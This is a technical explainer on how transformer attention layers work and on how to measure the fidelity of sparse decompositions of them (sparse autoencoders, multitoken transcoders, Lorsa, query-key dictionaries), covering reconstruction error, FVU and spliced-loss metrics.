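# Fidelity metrics for sparse decompositions of attention layers

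## How an attention layer works and how it is decomposed

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector for each token, and updates these vectors layer by layer to predict the next token. Its layers alternate between multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token's vector separately, and attention layers, which move information between tokens. At each position, an attention layer reads from some of the earlier tokens and copies part of their information to the current position.

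Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, in terms that people can follow. Attention layers are hard to interpret because their built-in parts seldom have one recognisable function each. Researchers therefore re-describe or replace the layer using a sparse decomposition, which is a large set of simpler parts, only a few of which are active on any token. Most decompositions are approximate, so anyone who relies on one needs to measure its fidelity. The available metrics test different things, ranging from the error in the layer's output to the effects of interventions on its internal vectors. A decomposition may reproduce a layer's outputs closely but misdescribe its routing, meaning which tokens the layer attends to and which properties of those tokens cause it to do so. Only some metrics can detect this error.

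### One attention head

An attention layer runs several heads in parallel and sums their outputs. Pythia-160M, a small open model common in interpretability research, has 12 heads per layer, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Each head takes its input from the residual stream, the vector $x_i$ that the model keeps for the token at position $i$. Every layer adds its output to this vector. A head has four learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. It computes its output at position $i$ as follows.

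1. The head forms a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at the reading position and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. Queries and keys are short vectors, often of length $d_{\text{head}} = 64$ or 128.
2. It computes an attention score for each pair of positions, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$.
3. The softmax function turns the scores into the attention pattern, a set of positive weights that sum to one for each query: $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}$.
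4. The head forms a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ for every token it can read and averages the values with these weights: $r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$.
5. It maps the result back to the residual stream as $W_O r_i$.

The output of the whole layer is $y_i = \sum_h W_O^h r_i^h$, where the superscript $h$ indexes the heads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) presents attention in this additive form but omits the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, which the score formula in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) includes.

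Suppose that three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three scores leaves the weights unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A fourth token would get almost no weight whether its score was −8 or −12, so very different sets of scores can produce nearly the same weights. Raising one token's score also lowers the weights of all the others.

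Since a head's attention weights must sum to one, it cannot give every token zero weight. When it has little to copy, it usually puts most of its weight on a single token, called an attention sink, which is typically the first in the text. *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, a LessWrong post from the winter 2023–24 cohort of the MATS research programme, describes a possible mechanism for this in GPT-2 Small. It reports a query-side direction that was active on a large share of tokens, and one of that direction's strongest key-side partners was active only on the marker that opens a text. The post suggests that the query direction works as a flag for switching heads off.

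Many recent models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions. The score then depends on the distance between the two tokens as well as on their content. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) writes the rotation for a distance $\tau = i - j$ as a matrix $R_\tau$ between query and key, so that $s_{ij} = q_i^\top R_\tau k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$.

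### Where to read and what to copy

The four matrices act only in two pairs. Leaving rotation aside, substitution gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \quad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_O r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \quad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ defines the QK circuit, which computes the attention scores and so determines which tokens the head attends to. The matrix $W_{OV}$ defines the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from those tokens. Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues named, illustrate both circuits. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, the QK circuit of an induction head matches the query at the second "Harry" to the key at "Potter", because that key carries the information that the previous token was "Harry". The head therefore attends to "Potter", and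 the OV circuit copies "Potter" forward, which raises the probability that the model predicts it.

The QK circuit is much harder to analyse than the OV circuit. Its score is bilinear, meaning that it multiplies features of the query token by features of the key token, and the score then passes through a softmax. Once the attention pattern is fixed, the rest of the head is linear, so several of the decompositions below take the pattern as given and describe the rest with ordinary linear algebra.

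Although the two circuits separate in the algebra, trained models may not use them independently. In *Progress on Attention*, a report of preliminary work at Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two are probably coupled, because features that a network learned jointly with the way they move between tokens were somewhat cleaner than features learned without that information. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) assumes this coupling and searches for key features that both raise the attention score and promote the output feature through their values. If the coupling is only partial, this search will miss key features that attract attention but contribute little to what the head copies.

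### Attention superposition

Most attention heads do more than one job, so they aren't natural units of explanation. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. One behaviour can also span several heads. Researchers call the combination attention superposition, by analogy with the way neurons seem to represent more features than there are neurons.

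Several lines of evidence support the idea, some more directly than others. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for the attention layers of Pythia-160M and measured how many of the original heads were needed to account for 90% of each learned unit. In their appendix, about half of the units come mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and a quarter from three or more. The main text gives the share spread over several heads as only about 25%, so this share is a rough estimate. One unit, which predicts the word "you" by induction, is split almost equally between two heads in layer 5.

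When Jermyn and colleagues forced each feature of their decomposition to act through a single head, the decomposition needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This result and the previous one both come from decompositions that might spread a behaviour across more heads than the model does. Bushnaq and colleagues intervened directly on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split the query weights of one layer into simple parts and removed these one at a time. Removing one part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any of the others made no distinguishable difference. This is good evidence that attending to the previous token is a behaviour of the layer as a whole, at least in a small model.

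Because of superposition, a single head's attention pattern is a poor guide to what the head is doing. The weight on a token may serve different behaviours on different inputs, and sometimes two at once. The decompositions below all split the layer into units other than heads, and they differ most in how they treat the attention pattern.

### Sparse autoencoders: no account of routing

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Kissane and colleagues apply it to the vectors $r_i^h$ of all heads in a layer, joined end to end, just before the output matrix:

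$$(r_i^1, \dots, r_i^H) \approx b + \sum_m f_m\, u_m .$$

Here $u_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, $b$ is a constant, and the activation $f_m$ is zero for most features on any given token. Because the decomposition covers all the heads together, one feature can draw on several of them. The length of the slice of $u_m$ that belongs to head $h$, relative to the other slices, indicates how strongly that head contributes to the feature.

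The activation also splits by source. If $e_m^h$ is the slice of the feature's encoder that reads head $h$, then the activation, before the step that sets negative values to zero and leaving constants aside, equals

$$\sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h \,(e_m^h \cdot v_j^h).$$

Each term is the share that came through one head from one earlier token. This procedure, called direct feature attribution, does not explain routing, because it uses the attention weights $A_{ij}^h$ that the original model computed. The autoencoder takes the heads' outputs as input after routing has taken place, and it contains no queries or keys. Jermyn and colleagues, who also trained such autoencoders, say that the autoencoders do not help explain how attention patterns form.

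### Multitoken transcoders: a borrowed pattern

A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input by way of sparse features. Ordinary transcoders stay within one token position, which suits MLPs. The multitoken transcoder (MTC) of Jermyn and colleagues extends the idea to attention. An encoder computes feature activations $f_m(x_j)$ at each source token. An attention step carries them forward, and a decoder writes them out at the destination. In the symbols used above, feature $m$ arrives at position $i$ with strength

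$$c_{m,i} = \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \sum_h \lambda_m^h A_{ij}^h \Big) f_m(x_j).$$

The MTC learns the numbers $\lambda_m^h$, called the feature's head loadings. They weight the original heads' attention patterns in the mixture that the feature uses to move information between tokens. Loadings can be negative, so some features attend positively to the present token and negatively to the one before it. An ordinary head can't do this because its attention weights must be positive. The team trained MTCs with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer and found many features that were easy to interpret. One attends to tokens that break a regularity, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s.

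The patterns $A_{ij}^h$ in the formula are borrowed patterns, meaning that the MTC takes them from the original model and only combines them. Comparing them with the original head by head would therefore show perfect agreement even if every feature in the MTC were meaningless. The MTC itself describes routing only through its loadings, which specify which heads carry which feature. The loadings can be wrong, and one could check them by disabling a head. The method does not explain why a head attended to a particular token.

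This gap matters most when the interesting step is the choice of which token to attend to. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it attends to one of the options and copies its letter. An explanation that takes the attention pattern as given can show that the letter "B" came from option B, but not how the model picked that option. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which show which features influence which on a given prompt, had the same problem because they treated attention patterns as constants. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that this made the graphs useless for many prompts.

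### Replacement layers and key-query dictionaries: a pattern of their own

A replacement layer computes its own queries and keys. Before turning to MTCs, Jermyn and colleagues trained such a layer, very wide and with many heads, to match the output of an original attention layer given the same input. They added a penalty that encouraged $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ to have low rank in each head. Some heads were interpretable, but the team set the approach aside because of training problems they could not resolve. They still think it is likely to work eventually.

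Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), from He and colleagues, is the main design to have come through this stage. A Lorsa head copies one number from each token and writes along one direction:

$$z_i^n = \sum_{j \le i} \tilde A_{ij}^{\,g}\,(w_n \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat y_i = \sum_{n \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i^n\, u_n .$$

Here $w_n$ is the direction that head $n$ reads, $u_n$ the direction it writes, and $\tilde A^{g}$ the pattern of the group $g$ to which the head belongs. Only the $K$ heads with the largest activations at a position contribute to the output there. The decomposition of Pythia-160M has about 6,000 heads per layer, with 64 active on each token, and that of Llama-3.1-8B has about 32,000, with 128 active.

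The groups are a compromise. Ideally each head would have a one-dimensional QK circuit to match its one-dimensional OV circuit. But performance dropped badly when the queries and keys were shorter than those of the original heads, or when there were fewer separate QK circuits than original heads. Full-sized query and key matrices for thousands of heads would require far too many parameters, so 64 heads share each set in Pythia-160M. This leaves 96 independent QK circuits per layer, compared with 256 in Llama-3.1-8B. He and colleagues point out that a group is then almost an ordinary attention head with a sparsity constraint on each dimension of its output. They also worry that the sharing may prevent anyone from understanding the heads independently.

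The terms of the sum for $z_i^n$, one for each source token, form the z pattern, which shows how much each source token contributed to an activation. Each term is an attention weight multiplied by a value, so a token can stand out because the head attends to it or because its value is large. The z pattern is easy to mistake for an attention pattern, which contains only the weights.

Lorsa's training minimises the squared difference between $\hat y_i$ and $y_i$. No term in this loss compares $\tilde A$ with the original attention patterns. He and colleagues also tested a version with its query and key weights fixed to those of the original layer, which in effect reuses the original patterns. Its output error was slightly higher than that of freely trained versions. They infer that Lorsa learns something about queries and keys that the original weights do not contain. This finding rules out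 plain copying, but it also means that Lorsa may reach the right output with attention patterns that differ from those of the layer it is used to explain.

The issue now extends beyond single layers. OpenMOSS, the team behind Lorsa, combined Lorsa layers with MLP transcoders in February 2026 to form what it calls Complete Replacement Models, according to its software page, *Llamascopium*. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate circuit graphs from such a model of Qwen3-1.7B, with Lorsa heads as nodes. Any errors in how Lorsa represents routing will appear in those graphs as part of the explanation.

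Paired key and query dictionaries also compute their own attention pattern, but they are trained to match the original one. In *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, two sparse dictionaries take the residual stream as input. One produces queries for every head in the layer, and the other produces keys. The post gives two reasons for training them to match the pattern instead of the query and key vectors. First, dictionaries trained separately on queries and keys would not show which keys matter to which queries. Second, much of the variation in the vectors is irrelevant because it only changes low scores that the softmax sends to zero.

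A further round of training finds the pairs that matter. The score for head $h$ becomes

$$\tilde s_{ij}^{\,h} = \sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i)\; \mu_{ab}^h M_{ab}^h\; g_b(x_j),$$

where $f_a$ and $g_b$ are activations of query and key features, $M_{ab}^h$ is the amount that the pair adds to the score, and $\mu_{ab}^h$ is a learned mask that removes the pairs the pattern can do without. With 2,400 features on each side and the 12 heads of a GPT-2 Small layer, the full table has about 69 million entries before masking.

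Jermyn and colleagues describe a stricter variant, QK diagonalization, in which each query feature interacts with exactly one key feature. Both methods model only the QK circuit and leave out values, so seeing their effect on predictions requires putting the rebuilt attention pattern back into the original layer.

### Explaining the original scores

The remaining approach decomposes the model's own attention scores rather than building a new pattern. Kamath and colleagues take an SAE of the residual stream, write $x_i$ and $x_j$ as sums of features plus an error, and multiply out the bilinear score. Each term pairs one component at the query with one at the key, and the terms add up to the model's actual score. Bushnaq and colleagues instead split the weights, writing $W_Q$ and $W_K$ as sums of rank-one parts, so that each pair of a query part and a key part contributes a share of the score.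 *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a way to look for interpretable low-rank pieces of the query-key space without autoencoders or training.

A decomposition whose terms sum exactly to an attention score can still explain that score incorrectly, because the same score can be split into terms in many ways, the error terms may be large, and a feature's label may be wrong. These methods do, however, decompose the scores that the model itself computed.

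One can also avoid the problem by changing the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further until most of its attention disappears. Circuits in the resulting model need on average 16.1 times fewer query-key token pairs to reach the same share of attribution. The explanations then hold for the altered model but may not carry over to the original.

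### What there is to measure in each case

A metric needs something to act on, and the source of the pattern determines what is there.

| Family | Source of the pattern | Output error | Agreement with the original pattern | Attribution to queries and keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs on attention outputs | None | Applies | Undefined | Impossible |
| Multitoken transcoders | Original heads, recombined | Applies | Perfect by construction | Impossible |
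| Lorsa | Own queries and keys, trained on the output | Applies | A real test | Explains Lorsa's scores |
| Paired key and query dictionaries | Own queries and keys, trained on the pattern | Only with the original values | The training target | Explains the rebuilt scores |
| Expansion in residual-stream features | Original model | No output of its own | Perfect by construction | Explains the original scores |

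Agreement between attention patterns means something different in almost every row. Lorsa's training never rewarded this agreement, so a high score would be informative. The score is also awkward to compute, because Lorsa's thousands of heads have no one-to-one partners among a dozen original heads. For the paired dictionaries, the same comparison on new text measures how well training succeeded, but not whether the model uses the features that the dictionaries found.

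The parameter decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues doesn't fit neatly into any of the rows. With all its parts in place, it reproduces the original weights, so its attention patterns trivially match the original ones. When the parts it marks as unnecessary on a given input are removed, the model computes its attention scores from the rest, and both output error and pattern agreement become meaningful tests.

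Researchers can test any method that identifies which features cause attention by intervening on the original model's queries and keys. If a Lorsa head attends to a token because of some feature there, then deleting that feature from the original layer's keys should also change the original heads' attention. Researchers can't run this test on SAEs on attention outputs or multitoken transcoders, because these methods don't identify such features.

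## Output reconstruction error

The most direct check on a decomposition is to run it on ordinary text and measure how far its output is from the original layer's. Sparse autoencoders, multitoken transcoders and Lorsa are all trained to minimise some version of this distance, so measuring it takes almost no extra work. Papers calculate it with several formulas, which can rank two reconstructions differently.

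### The formulas

Let $y$ be the layer's output at one token, $\hat y$ the reconstruction, $\bar y$ the mean output over the dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over tokens. The common measures are the mean squared error (MSE), the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the explained variance and the L2 norm error ratio:

$$\text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat y - y\|^2, \qquad \text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat y - y\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \bar y\|^2},$$

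$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \text{FVU}, \qquad \text{norm error ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat y - y\|}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y\|}.$$

Mean squared error (MSE) depends on the scale of the activations. A layer whose outputs are twice as large has four times the MSE for the same relative accuracy, so raw MSE is unsuitable for comparing layers or models. Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) corrects for scale by dividing the MSE by that of a baseline that always outputs the mean. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) uses the same baseline and calls the result normalised MSE. FVU is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, 1 for one as accurate as the mean, and above 1 for one that is worse.

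*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the norm error ratio alongside explained variance. Unlike explained variance, the ratio doesn't square the errors or subtract the mean, and either difference can change a ranking. Suppose a layer's outputs on four tokens are vectors of length 5 pointing up, down, left and right, so their mean is zero and their variance is 25. Reconstruction A misses every output by a distance of 1, while reconstruction B is exact on three tokens and misses the fourth by 3. A has the better explained variance (0.96 against 0.91), but B has the better norm error ratio (0.15 against 0.20).

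| Reconstruction | Error on each token | Norm error ratio | FVU | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) squares errors, so it penalises one large error more than several small ones. It can therefore rank a decomposition with several small errors above one with a single large error, even when the norm error ratio ranks them the other way. An attention head may do its distinctive work at only a few positions, and a decomposition that fails at just those positions will look worse under FVU.

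A large mean output can make the norm error ratio misleadingly low. For example, if a layer's output is a single number that alternates between 9 and 11, a reconstruction that always outputs 10 has a norm error ratio of about 0.1, which looks excellent. But its FVU is 1, because it captures none of the variation between tokens.

### Error at a given sparsity

Reconstruction gets easier as more features are active, and Gao and colleagues point out that it becomes trivial once the number of active features approaches the dimension of the vector. A reconstruction error is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding L0. Researchers usually train the same design at several sparsity levels and plot error against L0.

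*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives enough numbers to draw two such curves for autoencoders with 32,768 features, trained on the attention outputs of a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The two versions below differ in how they initialize the feature directions. A feature is dead if it never activates over 10 million tokens.

| L0 | Normalised MSE, random start | Dead features | Normalised MSE, subspace start | Dead features |
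|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.363 | 20,395 | 0.337 | 11 |
| 50 | 0.334 | 16,144 | 0.317 | 4 |
| 60 | 0.311 | 12,239 | 0.300 | 3 |
| 70 | 0.293 | 8,855 | 0.286 | 2 |
| 80 | 0.278 | 6,311 | 0.273 | 1 |

One can compare the curves at a fixed L0 or at a fixed error. With 50 active features, the error is 0.334 for the random start and 0.317 for the subspace start. Interpolation between the rows suggests that the random start needs about 49 active features to match the subspace start's error with 40. By an L0 of 70, this advantage has shrunk from about 20% to about 7%, so a comparison at a single point would give a misleading idea of its size.

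Designs that can't set L0 exactly require interpolation to compare their errors at the same L0. Gao and colleagues interpolate linearly after taking logarithms of L0 and the error. They also warn against comparing errors across dictionaries of different sizes, since a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach at the same L0.

L0 counts different things in different designs. An active autoencoder feature adds one direction scaled by one number, while an active Lorsa head also involves an attention pattern over all the earlier tokens. Sixty-four active heads are therefore a more complicated description of a layer than 64 active features, and error-sparsity curves don't correct for this difference.

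### Restricting transcoder features to one head

Jermyn and colleagues tested for attention superposition by comparing the L0 of two multitoken transcoders at matched MSE, one of them limited to a single head loading per feature. The limit usually raised L0 two- to fourfold. The limited transcoder's features also looked worse on inspection, and more of them linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

The comparison is good because both versions have the same inputs and training target and take their attention patterns from the same heads. Extra parameters probably don't explain the result, since each feature has few head loadings compared with its encoder and decoder parameters. However, choosing a single head is a discrete selection, which training may handle poorly. The team treated the result as moderate evidence for superposition, which seems right.

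The curves of reconstruction error against L0 for two designs can also cross. In another experiment, the team fixed the features by training them as an autoencoder and then moved each one through a single head. This did somewhat better than the ordinary single-head version at low L0 and high error, but about the same or substantially worse everywhere else. Neither design is better overall, so a paper that reported only one sparsity level could have found either one better.

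Another comparison in the same report is less reliable. Jermyn and colleagues trained autoencoders on the value vectors of two layers, separately and then together. The joint autoencoder needed roughly half the L0 to reach the same normalised MSE, which they interpreted as evidence that some attention behaviours span layers. They combined the errors of the separate autoencoders by adding the normalised errors and dividing by $\sqrt 2$. If the normalised error is the FVU and the layers have equal variance, they should have taken the average, and dividing by $\sqrt 2$ inflates the combined error by 41%. This may explain some of the joint autoencoder's reported advantage.

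### Lorsa against autoencoders

He et al. trained Lorsa modules and autoencoders at a range of sizes and sparsity levels on layer 3 of Pythia-160M. Lorsa ended with a higher loss than the autoencoders, and its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was also generally higher across the layers of both Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. The Lorsa version with fixed query and key weights had an FVU of 12.4%, compared with 11.2–11.3% for the freely trained versions.

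The gap between the two methods is weak evidence against Lorsa, because the autoencoder has the easier task. It receives the vector it must rebuild and only needs a sparse code for it. Lorsa has to predict that vector from the layer's input, and any mistake in routing or copying adds to its error.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares autoencoders with transcoders on an MLP whose true sparse features are known in advance. The transcoder has the harder task, because it must find both the input directions that activate features and the output directions that those features write, without receiving the output. It still did better on every metric in every configuration. The average best-match similarity between the autoencoder's directions and the true ones stayed between 0.365 and 0.469, where 1 would be perfect. The result may not hold for attention layers, but it is a reason to compare Lorsa's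 error with that of other replacement layers rather than with an autoencoder's.

### A chess-playing transformer

Lin and colleagues applied Lorsa to a network from the Leela Chess Zero project that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The network has 15 layers with 32 attention heads each, and it treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens. They replaced the MLPs with transcoders and the attention layers with Lorsa modules. Each Lorsa module had 16,384 heads, with 30 active on any square, and its query and key weights were initialized from those of the original attention layer.

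On randomly sampled positions, every replacement layer had a norm error ratio below 0.3 and an explained variance above 0.6. Lorsa's explained variance was lower in the middle layers. The team attributes this to information moving in a more complex and less linear way there.

The bounds of 0.3 on the norm error ratio and 0.6 on explained variance are further apart than they look. If all outputs had the same length and averaged to zero, and the errors were equally large on every square, a ratio of 0.3 would correspond to an explained variance of 0.91. A layer whose explained variance is near 0.6 must either concentrate its errors on some squares or have outputs with a large constant part, which makes the norm error ratio look better. Explained variance is the stricter measure here, and a value of 0.6 leaves up to 40% of the variation between squares unexplained.

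The study reports results at only one sparsity level, so it is hard to tell whether the middle layers resist decomposition or just need more than 30 active heads. Lin and colleagues also chose not to compare Lorsa features directly with the original heads' attention patterns, arguing that a Lorsa activation combines queries, keys and values. Their fidelity figures therefore measure only outputs.

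### Attention outputs occupy few dimensions

Attention outputs have a geometry that affects both the training of decompositions and the meaning of their scores. Wang and colleagues measured how evenly activations spread over the available directions, using the effective rank. One takes the singular values of the centred activations, which give the spread along each principal direction, divides them by their sum to get shares $p_k$, and computes

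$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

The effective rank ranges from 1, when a single direction has the entire share, to $d$, when all $d$ directions have equal shares. For attention outputs it was around 60% of the full dimension, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank of the attention output was about 2,500 of 4,096 dimensions. Keeping the top 39.1% of that layer's output directions was enough to recover 99% of the language-model loss that the output accounts for.

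The heads write into overlapping subspaces, and the output matrix $W_O$ then shrinks some directions further. Attention outputs had a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in all the models tested, but they did not always have a lower effective rank than the residual stream. In Qwen3-4B, the effective rank was 1,122 for attention outputs and 990 for the residual stream.

This geometry probably explains why so many features die. Features usually start as random directions in the full space, and many lie largely outside the subspace that attention outputs occupy, so they match every output poorly. In a design that keeps only the largest feature activations, such a feature is never selected, so it receives no training signal and never improves. On the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 features and an L0 of 64, 55% of the features were dead for attention outputs and 8% for the residual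 stream. Starting the features inside the active subspace prevents most of this. Combined with a change of optimiser, it reduced dead features from 87% to below 1% in a dictionary of about a million features. It also revived Lorsa heads, most of which were inactive in the work of He and colleagues. Wang and colleagues describe their finding as a correlation and the causal mechanism as unresolved, but the success of the remedy makes their account more credible.

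Output error is surprisingly insensitive to dead features. In the table above, almost half of the features in the randomly initialized dictionary were dead at an L0 of 50, and reviving nearly all of them lowered the error by only 5%.

The low dimensionality of attention outputs also makes a given L0 somewhat less strict for them than for MLP outputs. In a middle layer of Pythia-160M, attention outputs have an effective rank of 434, out of 768 dimensions. Lorsa's 64 active heads are therefore 8% of the full dimension but 15% of the effective rank.

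### Where the variance lies

FVU is an average over directions, weighted by how much variance each direction carries. A decomposition can ignore the low-variance directions at almost no cost to its score. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, work out an extreme case, in which a single direction dominates. If that direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

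$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{1} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

Autoencoders reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so it adds almost nothing to the total error. The total therefore understates the error in the other directions by a factor of about $1/(1-w_1)$, where $w_1$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance. In the residual stream of Qwen-2.5-7B, with $w_1$ at about 0.999, autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

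Those measurements are of the residual stream. An effective rank of 2,500 implies that attention outputs are much less concentrated, so their error is unlikely to be understated by as much. The weighting still understates it somewhat, because whatever a layer writes outside its main subspace hardly affects the score. This may be harmless on typical text, where a few directions account for most of the loss, but it could hide a failure on a rare behaviour that uses a low-variance direction. A simple precaution, used by Delisle and Tan, is to also report the error with the largest direction removed.

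Preprocessing changes the weighting too. For one released GPT-2 dictionary, Delisle and Tan found that the error outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the total error on raw activations, but 1.03 times the total when they first centred and rescaled each vector. Two papers can therefore use the same FVU formula and report figures that aren't comparable.

### Low error with the wrong parts

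Gao and colleagues noted in 2024 that the error-sparsity curve has a degenerate optimum. An infinitely wide dictionary could have a feature for every possible output vector, so a single active feature would reconstruct any output exactly. This decomposition would have an L0 of 1 and no error, but it would only list the outputs without explaining them.

A dictionary can explain most of the variance in activations and still miss most of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 active at a time, and trained four autoencoder designs on them with matching dictionary size and L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly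 all of them among the most common. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features per token, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, it recovered almost all of them, while the other three still failed, so the outcome depends on the design as well as on the metric.

Autoencoders trained on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B with every feature direction kept close to its random starting point explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for autoencoders trained without this restriction. An autoencoder can therefore achieve most of a good score while its feature directions stay close to their random starting points, at least in the residual stream.

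FVU also weights all variance equally, whether or not later layers use it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes autoencoders that Braun and colleagues trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. These autoencoders used fewer features for one high-variance direction, and scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. An autoencoder trained on reconstruction uses capacity to represent such a direction, which improves its FVU. As a result, ranking autoencoders by FVU can reverse their order on preserving predictions. The autoencoders in *ReSAE* (2026) explain less variance than standard ones at every sparsity level on Pythia-1.4B, but they preserve the model's predictions better when they replace several layers at once. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also finds that accuracy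 on a layer's output and accuracy of the whole model can diverge.

### Errors that Lorsa and autoencoders share

When He and colleagues compared the residual errors of Lorsa and autoencoders on the same attention layers, the layers with a high FVU for one method tended to have a high FVU for the other. Within a text, the two methods' errors were large on many of the same tokens and pointed in partly similar directions. These token-level comparisons covered three layers of Pythia-160M, using 64 tokens for error size and about 10,000 for direction. The team suggests that both methods miss very rare features, or parts of the output that are dense or nonlinear and so have no sparse description.

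Lorsa and the autoencoder can both leave out the same part of the layer, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. An autoencoder does no routing, so the error it shares with Lorsa probably has little to do with attending to the wrong tokens. If so, the size of Lorsa's error is a poor estimate of how badly it misroutes. The amount by which Lorsa's error exceeds the autoencoder's is a better indicator, although it also includes mistakes in the copied values.

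### What a low error establishes

A low error at a low L0 on held-out text shows that a few parts from a fixed dictionary are enough to rebuild most of the variation in the layer's output on similar text. It shows more for Lorsa than for an autoencoder, because Lorsa starts from the layer's input. A sparse set of attention heads, each writing along one direction, can then compute nearly the right output from the information the layer had. A high error shows that the decomposition isn't a complete description of the layer.

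In some decompositions, output reconstruction error can reveal routing mistakes, but a low error doesn't show that the routing is correct. If a Lorsa head reads from the wrong name in a sentence, it copies the wrong value and the error rises. The error doesn't rise if two tokens carry nearly the same value and the head reads from the wrong one, or if it reads from the right token because of the wrong feature. For autoencoders and multitoken transcoders, even a perfect output score provides no evidence about routing.

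## Model loss with the decomposition spliced in

Reconstruction error counts every deviation from a layer's output, including deviations that no later layer uses. To count only the errors that affect the model's predictions, researchers use splicing. They replace the layer's output with the reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

### The procedure and its scores

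A full test takes three runs over the same held-out text.

1. The intact model gives the reference loss $L_{\text{orig}}$. The loss on one token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.
2. In the spliced run, the decomposition receives its usual input. Its reconstruction goes into the residual stream instead of the true output. The later layers run as usual, and the average loss is $L_{\text{splice}}$.
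3. In the ablated run, something uninformative, such as a vector of zeros, overwrites the layer's output. The average loss is $L_{\text{abl}}$.

The loss increase is $L_{\text{splice}} - L_{\text{orig}}$, and the loss recovered compares this increase with the cost of losing the layer altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{splice}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{orig}}}.$$

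A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that does no better than the ablation scores 0%.

The loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so it can miss changes to the rest of the prediction. Suppose the intact model gives "Sally" a probability of 50%, "Mary" 49% and "Jane" 1%, while the spliced model gives "Sally" 50%, "Mary" 1% and "Jane" 49%. If the next token is "Sally", the loss is the same in both cases. A head that reads from the wrong name could easily cause such a swap. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does register it. With $P$ as the intact model's distribution over next tokens and $Q$ as the spliced model's,

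$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

which is about 1.87 nats in this example. KL divergence is also never negative, so a gain on one token can't cancel a loss on another, as happens with the average loss. A cruder alternative is top-1 agreement, the share of positions where both models rank the same token first.

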